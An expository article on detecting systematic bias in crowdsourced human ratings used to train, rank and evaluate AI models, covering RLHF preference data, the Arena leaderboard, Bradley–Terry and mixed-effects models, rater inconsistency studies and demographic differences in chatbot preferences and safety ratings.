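# Detecting Systematic Bias in Crowdsourced Ratings of AI Systems

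## How human ratings are used in AI, and when they are biased

Human ratings are judgements that people make about the output of AI systems. A rater might give an answer four out of five, judge it harmful, or prefer it to another answer to the same question. Raters may be paid crowdworkers, contractors at a data company or volunteers on a public website. An item is whatever they rate, such as an answer, a pair of answers or a document.

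Developers use human ratings to train AI models, rank them, and check automated graders. Each use assumes that the ratings reflect more than the opinions of the particular people who gave them, which is not always true. If raters lean in one direction because of who they are or the conditions they work under, the ratings have a systematic bias, meaning an error with a consistent direction. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not remove it.

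### Formats and uses

The most familiar format is a score on a scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example that runs from 1, for an incorrect or unhelpful answer, to 5, for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. However, one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, doubted that they could hold a large crowd of website visitors to one grading standard, so they used pairwise comparisons, in which the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Labels are a cruder format, in which the rater marks an item as harmful or harmless, or clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

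In practice, the formats overlap. Some early projects had raters compare two answers on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so allows no ties. According to Lambert, developers then reduced each result to a win or loss before training on it.

Most of these comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers start with a language model that can follow requests. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Raters judge only a small sample of answers, and the reward model extrapolates from that sample to everything the language model writes in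 training, so any bias in the sample carries over to the scores. Developers now also rely heavily on AI-generated feedback, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and that a smaller contract for it costs about $500,000.

The best-known public ranking is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and then picks the better answer, declares a tie or votes that "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. On 22 November 2026, its text ranking had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena had annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses.

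Human ratings are also used to evaluate automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers at a fraction of the cost of people. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable AI behaviour, six raters labelled 90 model responses as violating a given rule or not, with two raters per response. They agreed with the automated judge 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9% of the time, so by that measure the judge is almost as good as another person. But a judge that shared a bias common to all six raters would have scored just as well. Comparing a judge with the raters' combined label can also be misleading, because where raters disagree, it often makes the judge appear to match or surpass humans (*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, 2026).

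### From comparisons to scores

To turn a pile of pairwise votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor one strength score. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If the strengths a and b are equal, A wins half the time. If a is 1 higher than b, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the strengths, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change them. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

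Most reward models use the same formula, except that a neural network computes each answer's strength from its text. The penalty for each training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the rater's choice. If the chosen answer scored 2 above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13; if it scored 2 below, about 2.13. Training treats the rater's choice as correct, whatever the reason for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence in a wrong answer. If they do, the reward model will learn to reward confidence.

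Arena converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings. A gap of 400 points means odds of roughly 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. In the ranking of 22 November, the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the runner-up had 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of direct comparisons. The model in fifteenth place had 1,493 points, and even against that model the leader would be expected to win only about 55%. Because these margins are so small, a bias of one or two percentage points in how people vote could reorder the top of the ranking.

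According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Arena's founding paper did not test its assumption that each model has a single strength. If some voters prefer terse answers and others prefer chatty ones, a model's score is a blend that depends on how many of each voted.

### Noise and systematic bias

Suppose raters score an answer from 0 to 100. Their scores vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 20, and that average is 3 points too high because all the raters share some leaning. The variation around the average is noise. It pushes some ratings up and others down, so averaging reduces it. For n independent ratings, the standard error, which is the typical size of the noise left in the average, is 20/√n.

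With 25 ratings, the standard error is 4 points, which is enough to hide a bias of 3 points. With 2,500 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the bias is still 3. The usual 95% interval then extends about 0.8 points either side of a figure that is 3 points off, so a researcher who looks only at the interval will confidently rule out the right answer. The extra ratings cut the typical total error from 5 points to just over 3, and collecting more will not bring it below 3.

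Arena's *FAQ* tells visitors that the more they vote, the more "reliable and representative" the leaderboard becomes. More votes do make it more reliable by reducing noise, but they make it more representative only if the new voters resemble the people who were missing from the earlier votes.

Raters can agree with each other and still be biased. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two automated judges scored answers 23.0 and 9.5 points higher on average than human raters did. The judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human scores. Comparing the judges only with each other would have overstated how closely either one matched the human raters. Agreement among human raters can mislead in the same way when they share a bias.

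The effect of a bias depends on the rating format. A rater who scores every answer 3 points too high distorts comparisons with a fixed pass mark but not pairwise comparisons, because the extra points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If the rater adds those points only to long answers, both kinds of comparison are distorted. Lambert lists length, formatting and the opening words of an answer among the features that sway raters, and notes that such preferences easily pass into the final model.

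The hypothesis paper *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses illustrative numbers, not measurements from a real training run, to show how a small bias in ratings could grow during training. In its example, raters under strain make a fifth of all comparisons, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two answers. The comforting answer then wins 53% of comparisons that would otherwise have been even. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly will score it about 0.12 higher than the other answer. Training then multiplies the odds of producing it by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. Real training will not follow the ideal formula exactly, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute,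 because training towards high scores will amplify a small, steady error in them.

### Whose judgement, and under what conditions

The example of the 3-point error assumed that a right answer exists, as it does for a sum. For the question of which of two condolence messages is kinder, the only answer is what some group of people would say, so a claim of bias is meaningless until someone specifies that group, called the target population. The bias is then the average rating that the actual raters give under the actual conditions, minus the average rating that the target population would give under the intended conditions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) includes a target population in its mathematical formulation of RLHF, which starts from a set of human users "we are interested in" and aims for a model that reflects their preferences.

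The bias in a set of ratings depends on the population they are meant to represent. Suppose 60% of younger adults and 30% of older adults find a joke acceptable, and four-fifths of the raters are young. The ratings will come out at 54% acceptable. If the target is an adult population split evenly between young and old, the right figure is 45%, so the bias is 9 percentage points. Reweighting the two groups, known as post-stratification, could remove it. If the target is the users of an app with the same age mix as the raters, the same ratings have zero bias.

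Arena does not state whose preferences its ratings are meant to represent. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, which ran to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. These data may have been a good record of what English-speaking enthusiasts liked, but they were a lopsided record of what the world's users wanted. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out that the public data do not identify the voters, so outsiders can't easily determine how lopsided the votes are.

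The target should also specify the conditions under which people judge, since the same person may judge differently when rushed or tired. A developer who wants considered judgements should count the effect of haste as bias, while one who wants to know how users react at first glance may prefer hasty judgements. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their guidelines or their own values. A rater's personal taste is an error if the target is judgement according to the guidelines, but it is what a public leaderboard is meant to measure.

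### What to make of disagreement

Builders of labelled datasets long assumed that each item had one correct label, and averaged away disagreement as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how researchers came to challenge that assumption. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, so noise alone could not explain it. The researchers who take this view furthest call themselves perspectivists, and want to keep raters' differing answers in the data instead of reducing them to a single label. If one group finds a remark offensive and another does not, the average may match nobody's view, and calling either group biased assumes that the other is right.

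Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that some disagreement is of this kind but think researchers are too quick to assume it. Some raters have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or misread the task. Raters may also interpret the question differently, since "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. They also found that many raters contradict themselves on near-identical items. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) similarly attributes some of the variation in how people label the connections between sentences to misinterpretation.

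Ghafouri and colleagues raise several good objections to their own argument. Statistical models with separate terms for each rater might account for the inconsistency. The inconsistency might also come from inattention, but they reply that it persists among raters who pass attention checks. It might average out in a large dataset, but they reply that in their harm ratings it leaned towards permissiveness, so averaging would not remove it. They concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

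The two camps differ mainly in what they presume when a dataset shows a gap between groups, and they can't tell from the gap alone who is right. Asking raters the same question twice helps with absent or unstable opinions, but not with the "helpful" problem, since someone who always reads the word as "informative" will answer consistently. For that, researchers have to find out how each group understood the question. If both groups understood it the same way and each would repeat its answers, the gap reflects a real difference in their judgments, and researchers then have to decide how much each group should count. If not, they should fix the question first.

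### Where bias gets in

The choice of raters matters because people of different ages, political views or occupations may want different things from an answer, and recruiters rarely draw these groups in proportion to their share of the target population. Where raters live affects what they consider polite, offensive or clear. Ratings may also change over time, as raters tire during a shift or as standards rise over months because models improve. A value or item that a rater has just seen can act as an anchor, pulling later ratings towards it. Raters may also show confirmation bias, rating an answer higher because it agrees with what they already believe.

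A shift in ratings may have none of these causes. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, which then ran the site, reported that an older version of GPT-4 scored 49 points higher than a newer one. The site had retired the older version months earlier, so the voters might have changed since then, or people might really have preferred it. LMSYS put the older version back, and after about 1,000 new votes it was still performing well, which is evidence against a change in voters having caused the whole gap. Few rating projects can retest an old result this way. More often, several possible causes change at once. For example, if a company staffs its night shift from one country, the time of day and the raters' nationality change together.

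## Separating the effects of item, rater and circumstances

To find out what caused a shift in ratings, researchers record who rated what and under which conditions, compare ratings of the same items, and fit a statistical model with a separate term for each suspected cause. They then check whether the remaining difference is big enough to matter. Planning this before collecting ratings helps a great deal, because no model can separate two causes that always changed together.

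### How raw averages mislead

Suppose a company suspects that its weekend raters are harsher than its weekday raters. Each group has given 100 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, with these averages:

| Kind of answer | Weekday raters | Weekend raters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 80 (80 ratings) | 84 (20 ratings) |
| Medical | 50 (20 ratings) | 54 (80 ratings) |
| All answers | 74 | 60 |

The weekend average is 14 points lower, but weekend raters were 4 points more generous on both kinds of answer. They look harsh only because they mostly rated medical answers, which both groups score low. Comparing ratings within each kind of answer solves the problem in this example. In real data, the medical answers rated on weekends might also be worse than those rated on weekdays, so it is safer to compare ratings of exactly the same answers.

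Even then, a 4-point gap could come from who works at weekends rather than from the weekend itself. If the company employs students at weekends and nurses during the week, the students might rate just as generously on a Tuesday.

### What to record

Every rating record needs the item, the score and the rater's identifier. The identifier can be a random code, as long as it stays the same across sessions. Without identifiers, 1,000 ratings from ten people look the same as 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people.

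Researchers also need a timestamp and the rater's local time zone. At 02:00 Universal Time, it is 10 a.m. in Manila and, in winter, 9 p.m. in New York, so researchers can't judge how tired a rater was from a server's timestamp alone. They also need the order in which each rater saw the items, which shows what came just before each one and how much work the rater had already done. For pairwise comparisons, the record should include which answer appeared on the left. All records should include the version of the instructions, since a change in the instructions can affect the ratings in the same way as a change in the raters.

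Raters usually report traits such as age, country, occupation and first language in a survey, and some skip questions. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) studied 252 people who rated the safety of chatbot conversations, 44 of whom did not report their race or ethnicity. If people who skip a question rate differently from those who answer it, leaving them out adds another bias.

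### A model with a term for each cause

The standard tool is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates general effects while allowing each rater and each item its own baseline. In its simplest form,

rating = μ + item + rater + β × trait + γ × circumstance + error

where μ is the overall mean. Suppose μ is 65, an answer is 10 points better than average, its rater is 6 points harsher than average, and evening ratings run 2 points high. The model then predicts an evening rating of 71. If the rater actually gave 74, the other 3 points are error. In the weekend example, a model with a baseline for each answer would put the weekend raters about 4 points above the weekday raters instead of 14 below, provided that enough answers had ratings from both groups.

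The model treats the item and rater baselines as draws from two bell curves. The variances of these curves and of the error are called the variance components, and they show how much of the spread in ratings comes from items, from raters and from everything else. They also determine how much weight the model gives to a small number of ratings. Suppose raters' baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points and errors have a standard deviation of 20. If a rater's first four ratings average 12 points below expectation, the model estimates that rater's baseline at −6, because four ratings could easily average that low by chance. After 96 ratings with the same average, the estimate is −11.5.

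Leaving out the rater baselines can make a trait effect look far more certain than it is. With the same figures, a comparison of ten older raters with ten younger ones has a standard error of at least 4.5 points, however many answers they rate, because their baselines differ. A regression without rater baselines would treat the raters' thousands of ratings as independent and give a much smaller standard error.

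Homan and colleagues fitted models of this kind to about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations, each labelled safe, unsure or unsafe. Rater and conversation baselines alone accounted for 59% of the variation on the model's underlying scale. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%. The added variables accounted for 28% in the larger model, so they mostly explained differences that the baselines had already captured. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend the same family of models for AI benchmarks. Researchers have also used it on search-engine ratings to look for time-of-day effects, which a later section covers.

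A single baseline for each rater can hide changes in how they rate over time. As *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, standard rater models assume that severity and consistency do not depend on the order of the ratings. Detecting fatigue or drift therefore requires adding a term for time or position in the session.

In the pairwise version, the model predicts the log-odds that rater j prefers answer A to answer B:

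log-odds = (s_A − s_B) + γp + (βx_j + r_j)(z_A − z_B)

Here, s is an answer's strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and p is +1 if A appears on the left and −1 if it appears on the right. The trait x_j might be 1 for raters over 50 and 0 for everyone else, and z might be 1 for answers with bullet points and 0 for those without. The term r_j allows for each rater's own taste for bullet points.

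General harshness cancels out in any pairwise comparison, but a preference for one side of the screen or for some feature of the answers can still appear. If γ is 0.2, the left-hand answer wins 55% of otherwise even comparisons. If β is 0.4, raters over 50 choose the bulleted answer 60% of the time when younger raters split evenly. If a researcher adds age to a pairwise model without tying it to a feature of the answers, the age coefficient measures whether older people prefer "answer A", which is meaningless if the labels A and B are arbitrary.

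### What each part of the design can identify

Researchers can isolate the effect of anything they can assign at random. If a coin flip decides who works mornings and who works evenings, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, so a difference in their ratings measures the effect of the shift. Researchers can't assign a rater's age, but they can assign answers at random so that older and younger raters see comparable work. Any difference in ratings then comes from the raters, though the cause may be something associated with age, such as less experience with chatbots.

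When different groups of raters rate some of the same items, differences between raters can be separated from differences between items. If one team rates only the first half of a dataset and another team only the second half, higher ratings in one half could come from lenient raters or better answers. Part of the data that Homan and colleagues used has this problem. The first two phases of collection covered the same 990 conversations, so differences between conversations cannot explain a gap between those phases. The third phase used 350 new conversations and recruited raters only in the United States, whereas the earlier phases had also recruited in India. Phase was associated with the largest differences in ratings, but nobody can tell from the data how much of that came from the conversations and how much from the raters. Including a few dozen of the old conversations in the third phase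 would have helped to separate the two.

Repeated items show whether a rater is consistent. When a rater scores an answer 40 and others give it 80, a single rating cannot show whether the rater has a settled opinion or would score it 80 the next time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of answers were on a five-point scale and later judged some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 repeats and never moved by more than a point. This is reassuring, but with only 24 repeats, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%.

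Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. However, a rater with a steady bias will pass every such test. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), which used eight hidden repeats among one rater's 160 items, states that the repeats measure only that person's self-consistency, not agreement between people.

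A within-rater comparison compares the same person's ratings under two conditions, which removes the person's baseline. If baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points and errors have a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two people's ratings has a variance of 1,000. The difference between two ratings by one person has a variance of 200, so a researcher needs only a fifth as many comparisons for the same precision. The order of the conditions should be random, since the earlier rating may influence the later one. This method can show whether people of different nationalities react differently to some feature of an answer, but it cannot measure the overall effect of nationality or any other fixed trait.

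### What agreement cannot show

Many papers report agreement between raters as proof of quality. Simple percentages flatter the raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, two raters were within one point of each other on 78% to 84% of pairs, depending on the question, but people choosing at random from a five-point scale would manage 52%. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

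It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

Suppose that three answers deserve 40, 60 and 80, and that two raters both give them 50, 70 and 90. Krippendorff's alpha is 1, even though every rating is 10 points too high. Adding the same amount to all ratings changes neither the observed nor the expected disagreement, so alpha cannot detect the error. A mixed-effects model cannot detect it either, because the shared 10 points go into the overall mean. If all the raters overrate long answers, the error goes into the item baselines, and long answers look better than they are.

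In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models to judge social media comments on ten criteria related to hate speech. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the mixed-effects model that puts comments, criteria and rater severity on one scale. The models agreed closely on whether comments called for violence (alpha = 0.758), but when they chose a stronger answer option for that criterion, it did not reliably indicate a more violent comment. When Sachdeva and Boudol placed the models on a scale fitted to human ratings, all nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. They could detect this shared tendency only because they had human ratings to compare with. For human raters, the comparison might be an answer key, a different group of people or the same people under other conditions.

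Low agreement is also hard to interpret on its own. *VetScore* (2026) used a similar model to investigate low agreement about how harmful claims in veterinary advice could be, and found that some raters required substantially more potential harm than others before giving a higher score. Two such raters may rank the claims identically and still give them different scores. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) likewise separate the quality of AI outputs from raters' severity and their tendency to stay near the middle of the scale.

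### Whether groups read a criterion in the same way

If one group of raters scores answers as less helpful than another group does, it may be harsher in general, or it may mean something else by "helpful". Tests for differential item functioning, which come from educational testing, try to distinguish these explanations. (An "item" was originally a test question, but here it is a rating criterion.) Both groups score the same answers on several criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and helpfulness. The researcher then adjusts for each group's general severity and checks whether the groups' scores still differ on any one criterion.

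In a Rasch model, this means adding a term for the combination of group and criterion:

log-odds of the higher of two adjacent scores = answer − criterion − rater severity − threshold − (criterion × group)

If the last term is near zero for "helpful", the group is about as strict on helpfulness as its other scores would predict. If the term is 1, the group's odds of giving the higher score are 37% of what its other scores would predict.

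Two groups of raters can have the same average score even if they interpret a term differently. Suppose one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive. The first group will favour informative but cold answers, and the second will favour warm but vague ones. If the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the groups' average helpfulness scores may match. Researchers should therefore also test whether the gap between the groups changes with the type of answer. Even a clear gap doesn't explain why the groups differ, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their judgements.

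Sachdeva and Boudol ran a test of this kind on their nine models and found statistically significant results for 30 of the 90 combinations of model and criterion, far more than chance would produce. Every model applied the overall label "hate speech" more freely than its other ratings predicted, and most were stricter about "dehumanise", "violence" and "genocide". A single severity score for each model would not show these differences between criteria. Judging by the largest disagreements, the models seem to have taken the severe criteria more literally than people did.

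### When raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to test their claim that many ratings are not real preferences. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 raters' scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful various prompts are. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar prompts rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of within-rater shifts. By this rule, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

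I would not read either figure as a rate of self-contradiction.

In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply as well as a near-identical prompt, and different replies may deserve different scores. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of PRISM pairs put the rate at 54.9%. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance. For example, one pair matched a question about how a school records grades with a question about what personal details the school keeps. In about 106 cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which the paper's appendix classes as consistent. Without those cases, the PluriHarms rate would be about 20%.

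The three PluriHarms pairs that made the same request in different words are more informative. Across these pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences cancelled out as random noise would. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the wording shifted ratings in one direction, with averages of 79.6 and 64.7.

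To find out why people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
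| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

With so few cases, the share of non-attitudes among such contradictions could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The share among all ratings is unknown, because the sample contains only contradictions. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. The researchers classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but their sorting rule made that likely. PRISM raters scored replies during conversations, so two identical polite replies may have followed very different exchanges.

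The inconsistent raters' lean towards permissiveness matters most for systematic bias. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with a rater's average harm score. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues report that such filtering flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five raters and count 17 flipped prompts when the panels include only the more consistent half and 11 when they include only the less consistent half. The appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

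This analysis measured consistency without repeated ratings, by comparing how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme would therefore also count as inconsistent, and would look permissive because they gave the mild prompts low scores. The lean towards mildness may be real, but it needs checking with repeated ratings of the same prompts.

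Rater traits did not help predict this inconsistency. A mixed-effects model of 97 PluriHarms raters included race, gender, age, education, income, politics and psychological measures, and none had a clear effect. Of the remaining variation, 51% was between harm themes and only 11% between raters. Screening raters by these traits would therefore probably do little to reduce the inconsistency, although a sample of 97 cannot rule out small effects.

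Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether these checks cost too much for large projects, and reply that even a small set of repeats is useful. They acknowledge that human feedback may become less important as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, but expect it to remain central to safety and personalisation. They accept that the problem may be less common elsewhere, or too slight to affect finished models. They also concede that inconsistency can carry information. Someone who prefers A to B in 75% of settings may have a weak but real preference, and training on it can be reasonable. They object to treating all inconsistency as noise because a rating with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording.

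### Supporting a finding of no bias

A statistically insignificant result is poor evidence that a bias is absent, because a small study will often get one even when the bias exists. To support a finding of no bias, researchers have to decide how large a bias would matter and then show that the data make a bias of that size unlikely.

*Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems* (Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues, 2017) tested whether freelancers' race and gender affect the ratings their work receives. In four experiments, crowdworkers gave up to five stars to pieces of writing, each shown with a photo of its supposed author, who was a Black or white man or woman. The largest gap by the author's race or gender was 0.07 stars, and none was significant.

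Random clicking would also show no bias, so the experiments checked that raters were paying attention by making half the work deliberately worse. In the three experiments where each person rated one piece, the better work scored 0.64, 0.85 and 0.32 stars higher. In the other experiment, 105 people each rated four pieces, one from each combination of race and gender. A mixed-effects model again found a large effect of quality and almost no effect of race or gender.

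Thebault-Spieker and colleagues chose 0.2 stars as the smallest bias that would matter, partly because a drop of that size would not push a good Uber driver below the rating at which the company reportedly dismissed drivers. For the experiments with one rating per person, they started by treating every distribution of star ratings as equally likely, then updated this with the ratings they had collected. They then drew 10,000 plausible pairs of distributions and counted how often the averages differed by more than 0.2 stars. They adapted this method for the experiment with four ratings per person.

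The probability that white workers had an advantage of more than 0.2 stars was 18%, 3%, 4% and 1% in the four experiments. For men, it was 12%, 18%, 8% and 3%. The evidence against a bias of that size is good for race but weaker for gender, where the probability was below 5% in only one experiment. The test was one-sided, so it did not bound a bias in favour of Black or female workers. The result also may not extend to real marketplaces. The photos had plain backgrounds, the raters had not paid for the work, and an observational study by Hannák and colleagues found lower ratings for Black workers on TaskRabbit and Fiverr.

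Some results are inconclusive about whether bias exists. Homan and colleagues treated effects smaller than 0.05 on their model's scale as negligible and those of at least 0.30 as large. They estimated an 83% chance that the difference between men and women was more than negligible and a 38% chance that it was large. With results this uncertain, it makes sense to collect more data.

How large a bias researchers should try to rule out depends on how people will use the ratings. A bias of 0.2 stars may be harmless to a driver, but a shift of one percentage point in votes could reorder the top of Arena's leaderboard. To rule out a one-point difference in how often two groups of voters choose a given model, with one-sided 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 13,500 independent votes from each group, even if the observed difference were zero. Ruling out a five-point difference would take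 about 540 votes from each group.

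## Age, ethnicity, politics and other rater demographics

People of different ages, ethnic groups and political views differ, on average, in which AI answers they prefer and which they consider harmful. These gaps are usually much smaller than the differences between people within the same group. Researchers disagree about how much demographics matter, often because some test whether groups differ on average while others test whether demographics predict a person's ratings.

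### HUMAINE: age and chatbot preferences

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 chatbots based on comparisons by 23,404 people in the US and UK. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants, and they argue for the kind of recruited, demographically balanced sample that Prolific can supply. They have published the data, so others can check the analysis.

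Participants chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed chatbots at once. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions: task performance, communication style, conversational flow, trust and safety, and which chatbot was better overall. The researchers balanced recruitment across 22 groups. The US and the UK each had three age bands and four ethnic groups, and the US had three political groups while the UK had five. Each group had its own tournament, in which an algorithm favoured the pairings with the least certain outcome.

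The researchers then combined all the comparisons in one statistical model. It extends the Bradley–Terry model by allowing ties and by giving each chatbot an adjustment for each demographic group. For a given rater, chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is

d = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

where θ is a chatbot's overall strength and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the ratio exp(d) : ν : exp(−d), where ν determines how common ties are. Take two chatbots of equal overall strength, and suppose that A's adjustment for raters aged 18–34 is 0.2 and B's is −0.1. If ν is 0.22, which makes about 10% of even contests ties, these raters will prefer A 53% of the time and B 37% of the time.

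Each chatbot's adjustments average zero across age groups, and the same is true for ethnicity and politics. The model keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones, which makes it harder for a chatbot to reach an extreme rank in one group by luck. For the overall ranking, the researchers weighted the groups by their census shares. The model has no term for the individual rater, but the reported totals suggest that most people made only one or two comparisons, so there was little repetition for such a term to capture.

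Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. Rankings depended heavily on the raters' age. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Gemini ranked higher among older raters and was first in the older groups in both countries.

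Ranks exaggerate some of these differences. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in strength could move one of them several places. Chance must account for part of the 2.8. But chance also affected the ethnic and political groups, which had similar numbers of comparisons, so it probably doesn't explain why age stands out.

Participants chose their own topics, which is a bigger complication. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, a chatbot that was good at medical advice would rank higher among older people even if both groups judged answers the same way. Topic choice doesn't undermine predictions of which chatbot each age group will like, because people will bring their own topics to it anyway. But the rankings alone cannot show that younger and older people would rate the same answer differently.

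Older participants also declared more ties. On the overall question, the tie rate was 9.7% at ages 18–34 and 12.5% at 55 and over. On task performance it rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to distinguish chatbots by how useful they are. The pairing algorithm could also have given older participants more evenly matched chatbots, though that would probably have produced more ties on communication style too.

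In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust and safety were ties, so it provides little evidence about how groups differ there. Studies in which people rate deliberately provocative material provide better evidence.

### Combinations of traits in safety ratings

In 2023, Homan and colleagues analysed chatbot conversations from the DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) dataset. In one, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds enthusiastically. Of 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters.

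Broad groups like these can hide differences within them. To find those differences, researchers add a term for each combination of traits:

rating = baseline + a × woman + b × South Asian + c × (woman and South Asian) + …

If being a woman adds 0.1 to a rater's ratings, being South Asian adds 0.1, and being both adds a further 0.4, South Asian women will give ratings 0.6 above the baseline group's. A model without a term for the combination would wrongly attribute some of that extra 0.4 to all women and all South Asians. HUMAINE's model has this limitation because it only adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics.

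Homan and colleagues fitted a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each term and the probability of each. Race alone had no clear effect for most groups, but some combinations of race and gender did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call one unsafe. Adding combinations of traits improved the model's predictions slightly, but it explained 60.4% of the variation with or without them.

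The study is less useful on age because its results and discussion sections contradict each other. According to the results, each step to an older generation was associated with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the discussion, younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

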